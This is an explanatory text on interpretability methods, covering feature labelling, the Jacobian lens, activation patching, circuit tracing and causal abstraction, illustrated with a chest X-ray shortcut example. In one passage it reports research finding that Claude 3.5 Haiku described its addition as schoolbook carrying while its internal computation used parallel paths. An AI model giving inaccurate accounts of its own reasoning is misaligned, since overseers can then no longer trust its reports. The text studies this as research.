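Training an SAE produces numbered features without names. People or a language model usually label a feature by describing what the inputs that activate it most have in common. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that activates on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might call "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Metzger and colleagues suggest keeping every physician's label, reporting how much the labels agree, and asking a senior reviewer to decide only the cases that remain ambiguous.

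We can also test the two labels against each other. Troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, rises in an infarction but not in unstable angina. So text about a patient with chest pain at rest and repeatedly normal troponin should activate the feature strongly if the feature represents unstable angina and weakly if it represents infarction.

Physicians can agree on what a feature represents and all be wrong. Because drains and pneumothorax often occur together, a feature that responds only to drains could have many pneumothoraces among the images that activate it most strongly. Radiologists who looked through those images for a common diagnosis might unanimously label the feature "pneumothorax". They would learn more from images that show only one of the two, such as an untreated pneumothorax or a lung that has re-expanded while the drain is still in place.

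Researchers use the word "feature" both for something in the network and for something in the image. Williams and colleagues recommend the distinction philosophers make between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, here a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents, such as a chest drain. An SAE supplies candidate vehicles. A label is a hypothesis about a vehicle's content, and it can be false even if the vehicle is real and important.

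### Correlation, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding adapted three conditions from theories of representation to test such hypotheses about neural networks. The vehicle must carry information about the content, the network must use that information, and the vehicle must be capable of misrepresenting.

In a hospital's data, a direction that responds to drains will also carry information about pneumothorax, recent surgery and being a patient on a ward, because all of these are correlated with drains. Correlation in ordinary data is therefore evidence that the direction carries information, but it doesn't establish which of these the direction represents. Images in which they don't occur together can rule some out, as long as someone has thought of the right alternative.

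To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene on the representation and check that the network's behaviour changes in a way that fits the proposed content. Even then, the result may not separate rival hypotheses. Harding criticises iterative null space projection, which trains a linear classifier for a property, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats this until no such classifier can find the property. If researchers removed everything that predicts pneumothorax, they would probably also remove most of the information about drains. If the network's accuracy then fell, they could not tell whether it had been using information about pneumothorax or about drains.

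Something counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent. Smoke is correlated with fire, but smoke without fire isn't an error, so correlation alone isn't enough. A hypothesis about what a component represents should therefore specify when the component's activation would be an error. For example, a direction may respond to chest drains and raise the pneumothorax score, even for a patient whose lung has re-expanded around the drain. If the direction represents drains, it is correct about this patient, and the error lies in how later layers use it. If it represents pneumothorax, the direction itself is wrong.

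The direction responds to drains, which favours the label "drain", but the network uses it as evidence of pneumothorax, which favours "pneumothorax". The direction's other uses may help decide between them. In a network that also reports drains as a separate finding, like the commercial model with 124 findings, the same direction might raise the drain score too. It would then make more sense to say that the direction represents drains and that the network infers pneumothorax from them. In a network whose only output is a pneumothorax score, there may be no fact that decides between the two descriptions. An engineer can still say exactly what activates the direction and what it does. She needs to know both to repair the model, and the label "pneumothorax" alone would hide the fact that the direction responds to drains.

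Williams and colleagues mention other theories, on which a set of internal states represents a domain because the relations between the states share a structure with the domain, much as a map does with a town. Li and colleagues tested for such a structure in Gemma-2-2b. If the model represents the relation between a country and its capital, the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" in activation space should be parallel to the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern". At first the steps were not parallel, partly because of interference from irrelevant directions, such as one for word length. The match improved greatly once Li and colleagues removed these directions. A shared structure is less likely to arise by accident than a single correlation, but researchers still have to show that the model uses it.

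### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that labels directions by what they make a language model likely to say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has an activation vector for each token at each layer. The lens measures how a small change in the vector at one layer would change the vectors at the last layer, for that token and all later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 texts:

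*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t

Here *h*_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. The model already has a matrix that turns its final vectors into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying *J*_ℓ by this matrix gives each token a direction at layer ℓ. An activation with a large component along the "spider" direction would, on average across many texts, make the model more likely to output "spider" at some point. Averaging matters because an activation might lead to that word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text.

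When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's activations along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

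They also compared these directions with the fuller representations that a more conventional method finds. For 90 questions, they averaged the activations from prompts implying the same intermediate concept, then split the average into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part usually accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they prevented it from affecting the lens directions in later layers. Much of what correlates with a concept in a model's activations therefore has little to do with how the model reasons with that concept.

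The experiments are better evidence of what a part represents than a list of texts that strongly activate it, because the same swap has effects that fit the label in different tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps put the intended answer first, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps failed more often when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens, and number words did especially badly.

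In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues deliberately made the model misrepresent a passage. While it read Spanish text, they replaced its representation of "Spanish" with one of "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Its answers followed the altered representation even though the text was in Spanish, as one would expect if that representation stood for the passage's language.

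But the swap made no difference when the model had to continue the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often during this task as during the others, so the lens can show a concept that plays no part in the behaviour being studied. It can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model had to state the length of a line, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

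*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, was written at Anthropic's invitation to outside researchers. It includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. He reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model from another developer. He also considered a simpler explanation for the swaps, that France and Paris might share a general direction for Frenchness, so that changing the country changes the capital without an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues had found evidence against this explanation, since swapping the intermediate concept takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda finds that evidence persuasive overall, though the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he tried with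 Qwen. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely indicate others, and recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

The title of the Anthropic paper refers to the theory that information becomes conscious in humans when it is available to many processes in the brain at once. What the directions represent does not depend on whether the comparison to human consciousness holds.

For a medical model, the more serious limitation is that the lens labels a direction by what the model tends to write, not by what in the patient activates the direction. For example, a model that writes X-ray reports might have learned to write "pneumothorax" when it detects a drain. A direction that responds to drains would then make the model more likely to write "pneumothorax", and the lens could well give the direction that label. Swapping the direction would change the diagnosis, which would seem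 to confirm the label. To find the shortcut, researchers would still have to test the model on X-rays that show a drain or a pneumothorax but not both.

### From concepts to claims

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats a model's state as a bag of concepts. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, shows up as two separate words. It also doesn't show which concepts go together. If the lens showed "left", "right", "drain" and "collapse" in a model that writes radiology reports, a radiologist could not tell whether the model had located the drain on the left or the right. A list of active SAE features has the same weakness.

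David Chalmers has argued for what he calls propositional interpretability, the study of the propositions a system represents and its attitudes towards them. Williams and colleagues explain his point as being that talk of features obscures the difference between representing an object or property and representing that something is the case. "Drain" is a concept, but "the drain is in the left side of the chest" is a proposition, and only the proposition can be true or false of a patient. The attitude also matters, because a system that believes a house is on fire is in a very different state from one that intends to set it on fire, although the proposition is the same.

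Researchers have tried to find beliefs inside language models by training probes to tell true statements from false ones. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell described this in 2023 as extracting a model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the existing probes failed to generalise to new kinds of statement. They also argued that a state that carries information about truth is not a belief unless it guides what the system does. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new sets of statements to address the first objection and intervened on the model's activations to address the second. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed that a state is a belief to the degree that it meets several such requirements.

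This matters in medicine because clinical text often mentions conditions that the patient may not have. A clinician may request an X-ray to exclude pneumothorax, and the radiologist may report that there is none. A "pneumothorax" feature might be active on both the request and the report, and nobody could tell from its activation alone whether the model represented the condition as suspected, present or absent.

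## Trace how the parts produce the behaviour

A "pneumothorax" feature that is active while a model reads a request for an X-ray may contribute to the answer or have no effect on it. To find out, researchers have to trace what the feature receives from earlier parts of the model and what it passes on to later ones. The result is a circuit, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define as a subgraph. If the network is drawn as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as the lines between them, a circuit is the set of nodes and lines that carries out one identifiable computation. Researchers look for circuits by studying the weights and activations of an unaltered network, by changing a part and observing the effect, or both.

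### The curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 classifies photographs. In its early layers, a small grid of weights called a filter slides over the image and computes an activation at each position, so a pattern has the same effect wherever it appears. Chris Olah and his colleagues set out to explain the first five layers, and Kästner and Crook present this work as a model of how to investigate a network.

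They began with feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image, rather than the weights, to raise the activation of a chosen neuron. For some neurons, this produced an image of curves. The team made such images for the neurons in all five layers, labelled them, and sorted the neurons into families, such as colour contrasts, lines, curves, and Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle.

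The families made it practical to read the weights. Starting from the curve detectors, the researchers traced strong connections back through earlier neurons, step by step, to the pixels. They found that Gabor filters combine into rough "proto-lines", proto-lines into lines and early curves, and these into curves. An arch, for example, rises on the left, is level at the top and falls on the right. A neuron can detect arches if it has positive weights from detectors of the matching slope at each of these places and negative weights from detectors of the wrong slope. Detectors for curves that face other ways use a rotated version of the same arrangement, so an explanation of one detector covers much of the rest.

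Photographs alone could not rule out that the neurons detected a limited set of curved objects, such as wheels and plates, instead of curves in general. The team therefore drew artificial curves that belonged to no object. The neurons responded to these curves across a wide range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture. They also responded weakly to straight edges and angles, which could suggest a second function. *Curve Detectors*, the team's first article on these neurons, argues that the proposed circuit accounts for these weak responses, because a neuron that builds curves from lines would respond weakly to such shapes anyway.

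Finally, Olah rebuilt the circuit by setting a network's weights by hand, using the algorithm the team had found. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Curve Circuits* that the rebuilt curve neurons behaved approximately like the original ones across a range of radii and orientations. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe what it does in a few English sentences. Kästner and Crook regard the rebuilding as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed.

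The rebuilt network shows that the algorithm is enough to produce these responses. This alone does not show that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm, since different networks can give the same outputs. The case that InceptionV1 does use it is strong because the researchers took the algorithm from InceptionV1's weights and then found that it worked. If they had misread the weights, the rebuilt network would probably have behaved differently.

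However, their list of parts was incomplete. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found that at least some seemingly uninterpretable neurons help represent interpretable features.

The circuit also ends at the curve detectors, so it explains why a neuron responds to a curve but not how that response affects the final classification. A similar account of the X-ray network would show how it builds a tube detector from edges and lines, but the radiologist still wouldn't know whether the tube detector raised the pneumothorax score.

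### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular internal state affects the output. Researchers choose two inputs that differ in one respect and copy part of the network's state from one run into the other.

Consider a language model that has to continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". If Mary gives the drink instead, the right answer is "John". We can call the first sentence the clean input and the second the corrupted one. The measure is how far "Mary" leads "John" in logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose that "Mary" leads by 4.0 on the clean input and by −1.0 on the corrupted one, which means that "John" is ahead. The test then has three steps:

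1. Run the model on the clean input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input, but replace the activation of one part with the stored one.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual and measure the lead again.

If the lead is now 3.0, the patch has recovered most of the difference between the two runs:

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3.0 − (−1.0)) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 4.0 / 5.0 = 80%

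This percentage depends on the unit of measurement. If we consider only the two names, the probability of "Mary" is about 98% in the clean run, 27% in the corrupted run and 95% after the patch. The same patch therefore recovers 96% of the effect when the effect is measured by probability.

The 80% recovered also isn't the part's share of the effect, because shares can't add up to more than 100%. If an early part passes its information to a later one, patching either of them might recover 80%, for a total of 160%. When parts are redundant, the result also depends on the direction of patching. Suppose that either of two parts is enough to produce "Mary". Copying the clean activation of one into the corrupted run would recover the whole effect, but copying its corrupted activation into the clean run would change nothing, because the other part would still produce the right answer. An analyst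 who ran only the first test would conclude that the part was all that mattered, and one who ran only the second would conclude that it didn't matter at all.

The choice of inputs determines what a patch can reveal. To test for the shortcut in the X-ray network, researchers could take an image with a chest drain, paint the drain out of a copy, and run the network on both. They would then copy the activation along the suspected drain direction from the first run into the second. If the pneumothorax score rose, that activation would be carrying some of the drain's effect on the score. If the second image came from another patient, the lungs would differ too, and the patch might also transfer information about them.

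*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes patching as part of a cycle. Researchers divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. If a test fails, they revise the parts or the hypothesis and test again. TransformerLens, an open-source library that Neel Nanda originally developed, makes such experiments easy on small language models because it lets researchers store and replace activations while the model runs.

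### The indirect-object circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues used sentences like the ones about Mary and John in a 2023 study of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Barez and colleagues list the study among the early attempts to extend circuit research from image networks to language models. The model is tiny by current standards, so the case is dated, but it remains the classic example of a circuit in a language model.

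Like most language models, GPT-2 small is a transformer. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, and two kinds of component in each layer add to it. MLP layers, made of units like those in the X-ray network, process the information at one token. Attention heads move information between tokens. One part of a head determines which earlier token it attends to, and another determines what it copies from there.

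Wang and colleagues traced the choice of "Mary" to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In outline, the circuit has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared in the sentence.
2. Others carry this information to the last token, where it reduces attention to "John".
3. Heads called name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

When the researchers switched off the name movers, other heads took over part of their work. The same could happen in the X-ray network, so if an engineer switches off the drain units and the score stays the same, she can't conclude that the units had no effect on it before.

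### Attribution graphs

Whole attention heads are crude parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that large components play many unrelated roles across different inputs. Patching also requires researchers to choose which part to test. The Anthropic team wanted a method that would start from features and produce a candidate mechanism without a prior hypothesis.

The method begins with a replacement model. An SAE doesn't show how the next layer computes its own state from the features it finds. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take over the work of the MLP layers. The features at layer *k* read the residual stream *x*ₖ, and the output of the MLP at layer ℓ is predicted from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

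*a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*W*ₑ,ₖ *x*ₖ)

*ŷ*_ℓ = Σ *W*_d,k→ℓ *a*ₖ, summed over all *k* ≤ ℓ

Only a few of a transcoder's features are active at a time, as in an SAE. The attention heads stay as they were. In a research model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder had 10 million features. When it replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test set left out tokens that the original model got wrong and tokens that it predicted with high confidence.

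A model that matches the original only half the time is a poor guide to it, so the researchers build a closer copy for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and they fix the attention patterns at their original values. The copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms would produce it even if the features were meaningless.

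An attribution graph shows how the copy reaches its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The line from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *aₛ* × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *aₛ* is the source's activation and *w* is the strength of the connection. With attention fixed, a feature's input is simply the sum of the lines that lead into it. If a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 2 has a connection of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 1.2. If an error term contributes another 0.3 and nothing else does, "Dallas" accounts for 80% of the input. Nothing leads into an error term, so an analyst who traces a path back to one can go no further.

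Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines. A pruning program scores each node by its influence on the output along all possible paths and removes the weakest. It typically removes about nine nodes in ten, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A completeness score measures roughly how much of the input to important nodes comes from features still in the graph. In one graph, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27, so a graph small enough to read at a glance leaves out a good deal.

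The researchers then group features by hand. For the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. This is a sensible way to handle features that the transcoder has split, but another analyst might group them differently.

### Checking a graph against the model

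*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "capital" to features that promote naming a capital. Both paths led to features that promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

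Because a graph describes the copy, Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the features for naming a capital hardly changed, as expected from the graph. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". The spider and ant swap described earlier is similar evidence for an intermediate concept, but in the Dallas experiment the researchers had also predicted which other features would change.

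They chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the account to fit the results. Some of the checks are weaker than they look, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and some effects on features before that layer are therefore bound to match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. Ameisen and colleagues also say that they usually alter several features at once, try a range of layers and use the layer with the largest effect. A successful test of this kind supports the broad mechanism, but not every connection in the graph.

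In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature in the original model and measured the effect on another. The effects matched the influence shown in the graphs fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably accurate for effects one layer later but much worse over many layers, which matters for long chains of reasoning.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

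Addition is a good test of the method because researchers can check a feature on every case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. They then traced how the model reached 95 for 36 + 59.

The model computed the answer along parallel paths. One path was approximate, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to features for a sum near 92. Another handled only the last digits, so that a 6 and a 9 led to a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

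The last-digit path depends on what the team calls lookup table features, which are active for a particular pair of digits, such as 6 and 9. There is a mathematical reason for this extra step. A feature's input is a sum of one amount for the first number and another for the second. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair that adds up to 5. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to be positive. But those two inputs contain the same four amounts as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two pairs have the same total:

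input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

At least one of the inputs on the right must then be positive too, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining them.

Interventions supported the division into paths. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left most of the approximate path intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

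Lindsey and colleagues also found the same lookup feature active outside arithmetic, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. That year is 1959 plus 36, so the last digits being added are again 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature performs a step of addition and doesn't merely respond to the format of a sum.

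Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph for its answer showed the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data and learned to add by a separate process.

The evidence for the parallel paths is stronger than the evidence that the model never carries a 1. The researchers tested the paths by intervening on them, but their graph omits part of the computation and could have missed a carrying step. The finding also applies only to one-word answers. A model that wrote out its working first could use that text to reach the answer.

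Even with addition, the researchers mislabelled features when they looked only at ordinary text. For example, they thought the feature for 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5 until they checked it against the full grid of problems. Nobody can draw up a complete grid of chest X-rays or clinical notes, so it would be harder to discover similar labelling mistakes in a medical model, including in a graph of how it reaches a diagnosis.

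### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to quantify, and it depends on which prompts they chose and what they judged satisfying. The published cases are successes, and even in these, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. The estimate suggests that an analyst who picks a new prompt should expect to fail more often than not.

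Many failures involve attention. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. Medical exams often use the same format, and there too a graph could leave out the step that a clinician most wants explained.

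In other cases the error terms hide the mechanism. When the team traced the model's refusal of a deliberately misspelled request for malware, almost every node on the misspelled words was an error term, so the trace did not show what had triggered the refusal.

Inactive features can also matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and a familiar name suppresses them. If the model answers a question it should have declined, part of the explanation is that these features were inactive, and the graph omits inactive features by default. Researchers can find some of them by comparing two prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented person called Michael Batkin. A radiologist who asks why a model missed a pneumothorax also wants to know why something failed to activate, and a natural first step would be to compare the image with a similar one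 that the model got right.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), from Anthropic, addresses the problem with attention by adding pairs of features to attribution graphs, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier suggested explaining attention with such pairs. The software package circuit-tracer, described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, has made the method easier for others to use. It builds the graphs and lets users test them by changing features, but it requires a model that already has trained transcoders. For a model without them, Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers can build graphs from the MLP's own neurons, which avoids training transcoders but brings back the problem of polysemantic neurons.

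## Test whether the account is true of the model

The interventions described so far mostly test one part or one connection at a time. A proposed circuit can pass several such tests and still omit much of the mechanism or assign the right parts the wrong roles. Researchers therefore also test the account as a whole, by checking whether the proposed parts produce the behaviour without the rest of the network and whether the model's intermediate steps match those in the account.

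### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their indirect-object circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own. It is complete if it includes every part that contributes to the behaviour, and minimal if it includes nothing else.

To isolate a circuit, researchers run the whole network but overwrite the activations of every part outside the circuit. Barez and colleagues call the resulting measure sufficiency. They pair it with necessity, for which researchers overwrite the circuit and leave the rest alone:

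sufficiency = (score with everything outside the circuit overwritten) / (normal score)

necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit overwritten) / (normal score)

Each score is an average over many inputs. Researchers often require both measures to be high before they call a circuit faithful.

Overwriting a part is a form of ablation, and the result depends on what researchers put in the part's place. Suppose the X-ray network computes its pneumothorax score as

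score = 0.1*u* + 0.3*d* + 0.2*e*

where *u* is about 2 on every image, *d* is 1 if there is a drain, and *e* is 1 if a lung edge is visible. An image with both findings scores 0.7. An engineer proposes that the circuit consists of *d* alone, so she overwrites *u* and *e*:

| What replaces *u* and *e* | New score | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.3 | 43% |
| Values from an image with neither finding | 0.5 | 71% |
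| Averages over images of which half show a lung edge | 0.6 | 86% |
| Values from the same image with the drain painted out | 0.7 | 100% |

The circuit is the same in every row. Zero gives the lowest figure because it removes the constant contribution of *u*, which is unrelated to either finding. In a real network, it can also put the later layers in a state that no image would produce. The painted-out copy gives 100% because the lung edge is still visible in it. It is a good comparison for explaining the drain's effect but a bad one for the whole score.

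The painted-out copy also makes the test easy to pass. Its own score is 0.4, so a circuit with no parts would have a sufficiency of 57%. A percentage therefore means little unless researchers report what they put in place of the other parts and how well a trivial circuit does. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the circuit with the same number of randomly chosen parts.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If the network has a second drain unit that becomes active only when the first is off, a circuit with just the first unit still reproduces the score perfectly. Researchers expose the omission by removing the same parts from the circuit and the full network and comparing the results. Without the first unit, the full network's score stays at 0.7 because the second unit takes over, but the circuit's score falls. A complete circuit would match the full network whichever of the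 circuit's parts they removed.

The same redundancy complicates minimality, because removing either drain unit alone changes nothing. So a part belongs in a minimal circuit if removing it makes a difference once some set of other parts is gone. Large circuits have too many sets to try them all, so researchers have to test a sample. The indirect-object circuit, for example, has 26 attention heads, which form about 67 million sets.

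According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. An analyst who reads that a circuit is faithful should check how much of the variance it explains and which inputs account for the rest. In a medical model, those inputs could be the untreated patients.

### One interchange intervention

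A circuit could reproduce the network's outputs even if researchers misunderstand what its parts do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's activations at each layer.

Causal abstraction makes the second requirement testable. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on a state has the same effect as intervening on the matching variable.

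Researchers might hypothesize that a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, first computes *a* + *b*, holds the sum in a certain internal state, and then adds *c*. To test this, they run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), and copy that state from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the state now holds 4 + 5 = 9, the network still adds the 3 from the base input, and the answer should be 12. The network normally answers 6 for the base input and 15 for the source input, so it would be unlikely to answer 12 by accident.

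This operation is activation patching, but the algorithm gives an exact prediction for every pair of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted result. When there are only two possible answers, guessing gives about 50%, so an accuracy of 60% is poor evidence.

The choice of inputs matters here too. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the answer would also be 12 if the state held *b* + *c* or *a* + *c*, since each source number is exactly 3 more than the base number. Another source separates the three hypotheses:

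| What the state holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (3, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 13 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 8 |
| The whole sum | 15 | 17 |

In causal scrubbing, another method that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers replace a state with one from an input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, then check whether the behaviour stays the same. If the state holds only *a* + *b*, then copying it from the run on (0, 3, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should leave the answer at 6, because 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 are equal.

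In a real network, the sum probably won't sit in a single unit. Distributed alignment search, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for it among directions in a layer's activations. A training program learns an alignment map, which re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates between two runs and convert the result back into ordinary activations. The program adjusts the map until the swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts. Because training fits the map to the hypothesis being tested, only swaps left out of training can count as evidence.

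### Many accounts of one small network

More than one account may get perfect scores. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine a unique set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations and asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then checks that the first condition is true and the second is false. Another computes whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then checks whether either condition is true. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate values are 1 in the first algorithm and 0 in the second, so the algorithms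 are different mechanisms.

The network was small enough for an almost exhaustive search. Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 interpretations of its units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They then worked in reverse, taking two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

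The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once allowed fewer accounts, though the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

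These totals exaggerate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues did not require the circuits to be minimal, so two of them can differ only by a unit that does nothing. A network can carry the same value through successive layers, so finding one variable in two places is not a contradiction. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves few distinct swaps that could expose a false hypothesis. But two different algorithms did pass the field's strictest causal test with perfect scores, and an engineer who had tried only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

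### Mappings that make any algorithm fit

A deeper difficulty is that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the mapping may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any mapping is allowed and the swapped states come from real inputs, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it.

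The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. Every output is reachable from some state of each layer.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions roughly hold for ordinary networks. The result follows because, when a layer preserves everything about the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's answer after a swap, and select a state from which the later layers produce that answer. The mapping would succeed even if nothing in the network corresponded to the algorithm's steps. For example, a network that adds *b* and *c* first would pass as one that adds *a* and *b* first.

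In practice the mappings have to be learned, and Sutter and colleagues tested whether a training program could find them. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, accuracy was high in the early layers of a small trained network and much lower in the third. With flexible non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. Flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

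The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. Flexible maps gave 100% accuracy for randomly initialised models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so they can't be using the algorithm, and the map must have supplied the solution.

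### Plausible features in random networks

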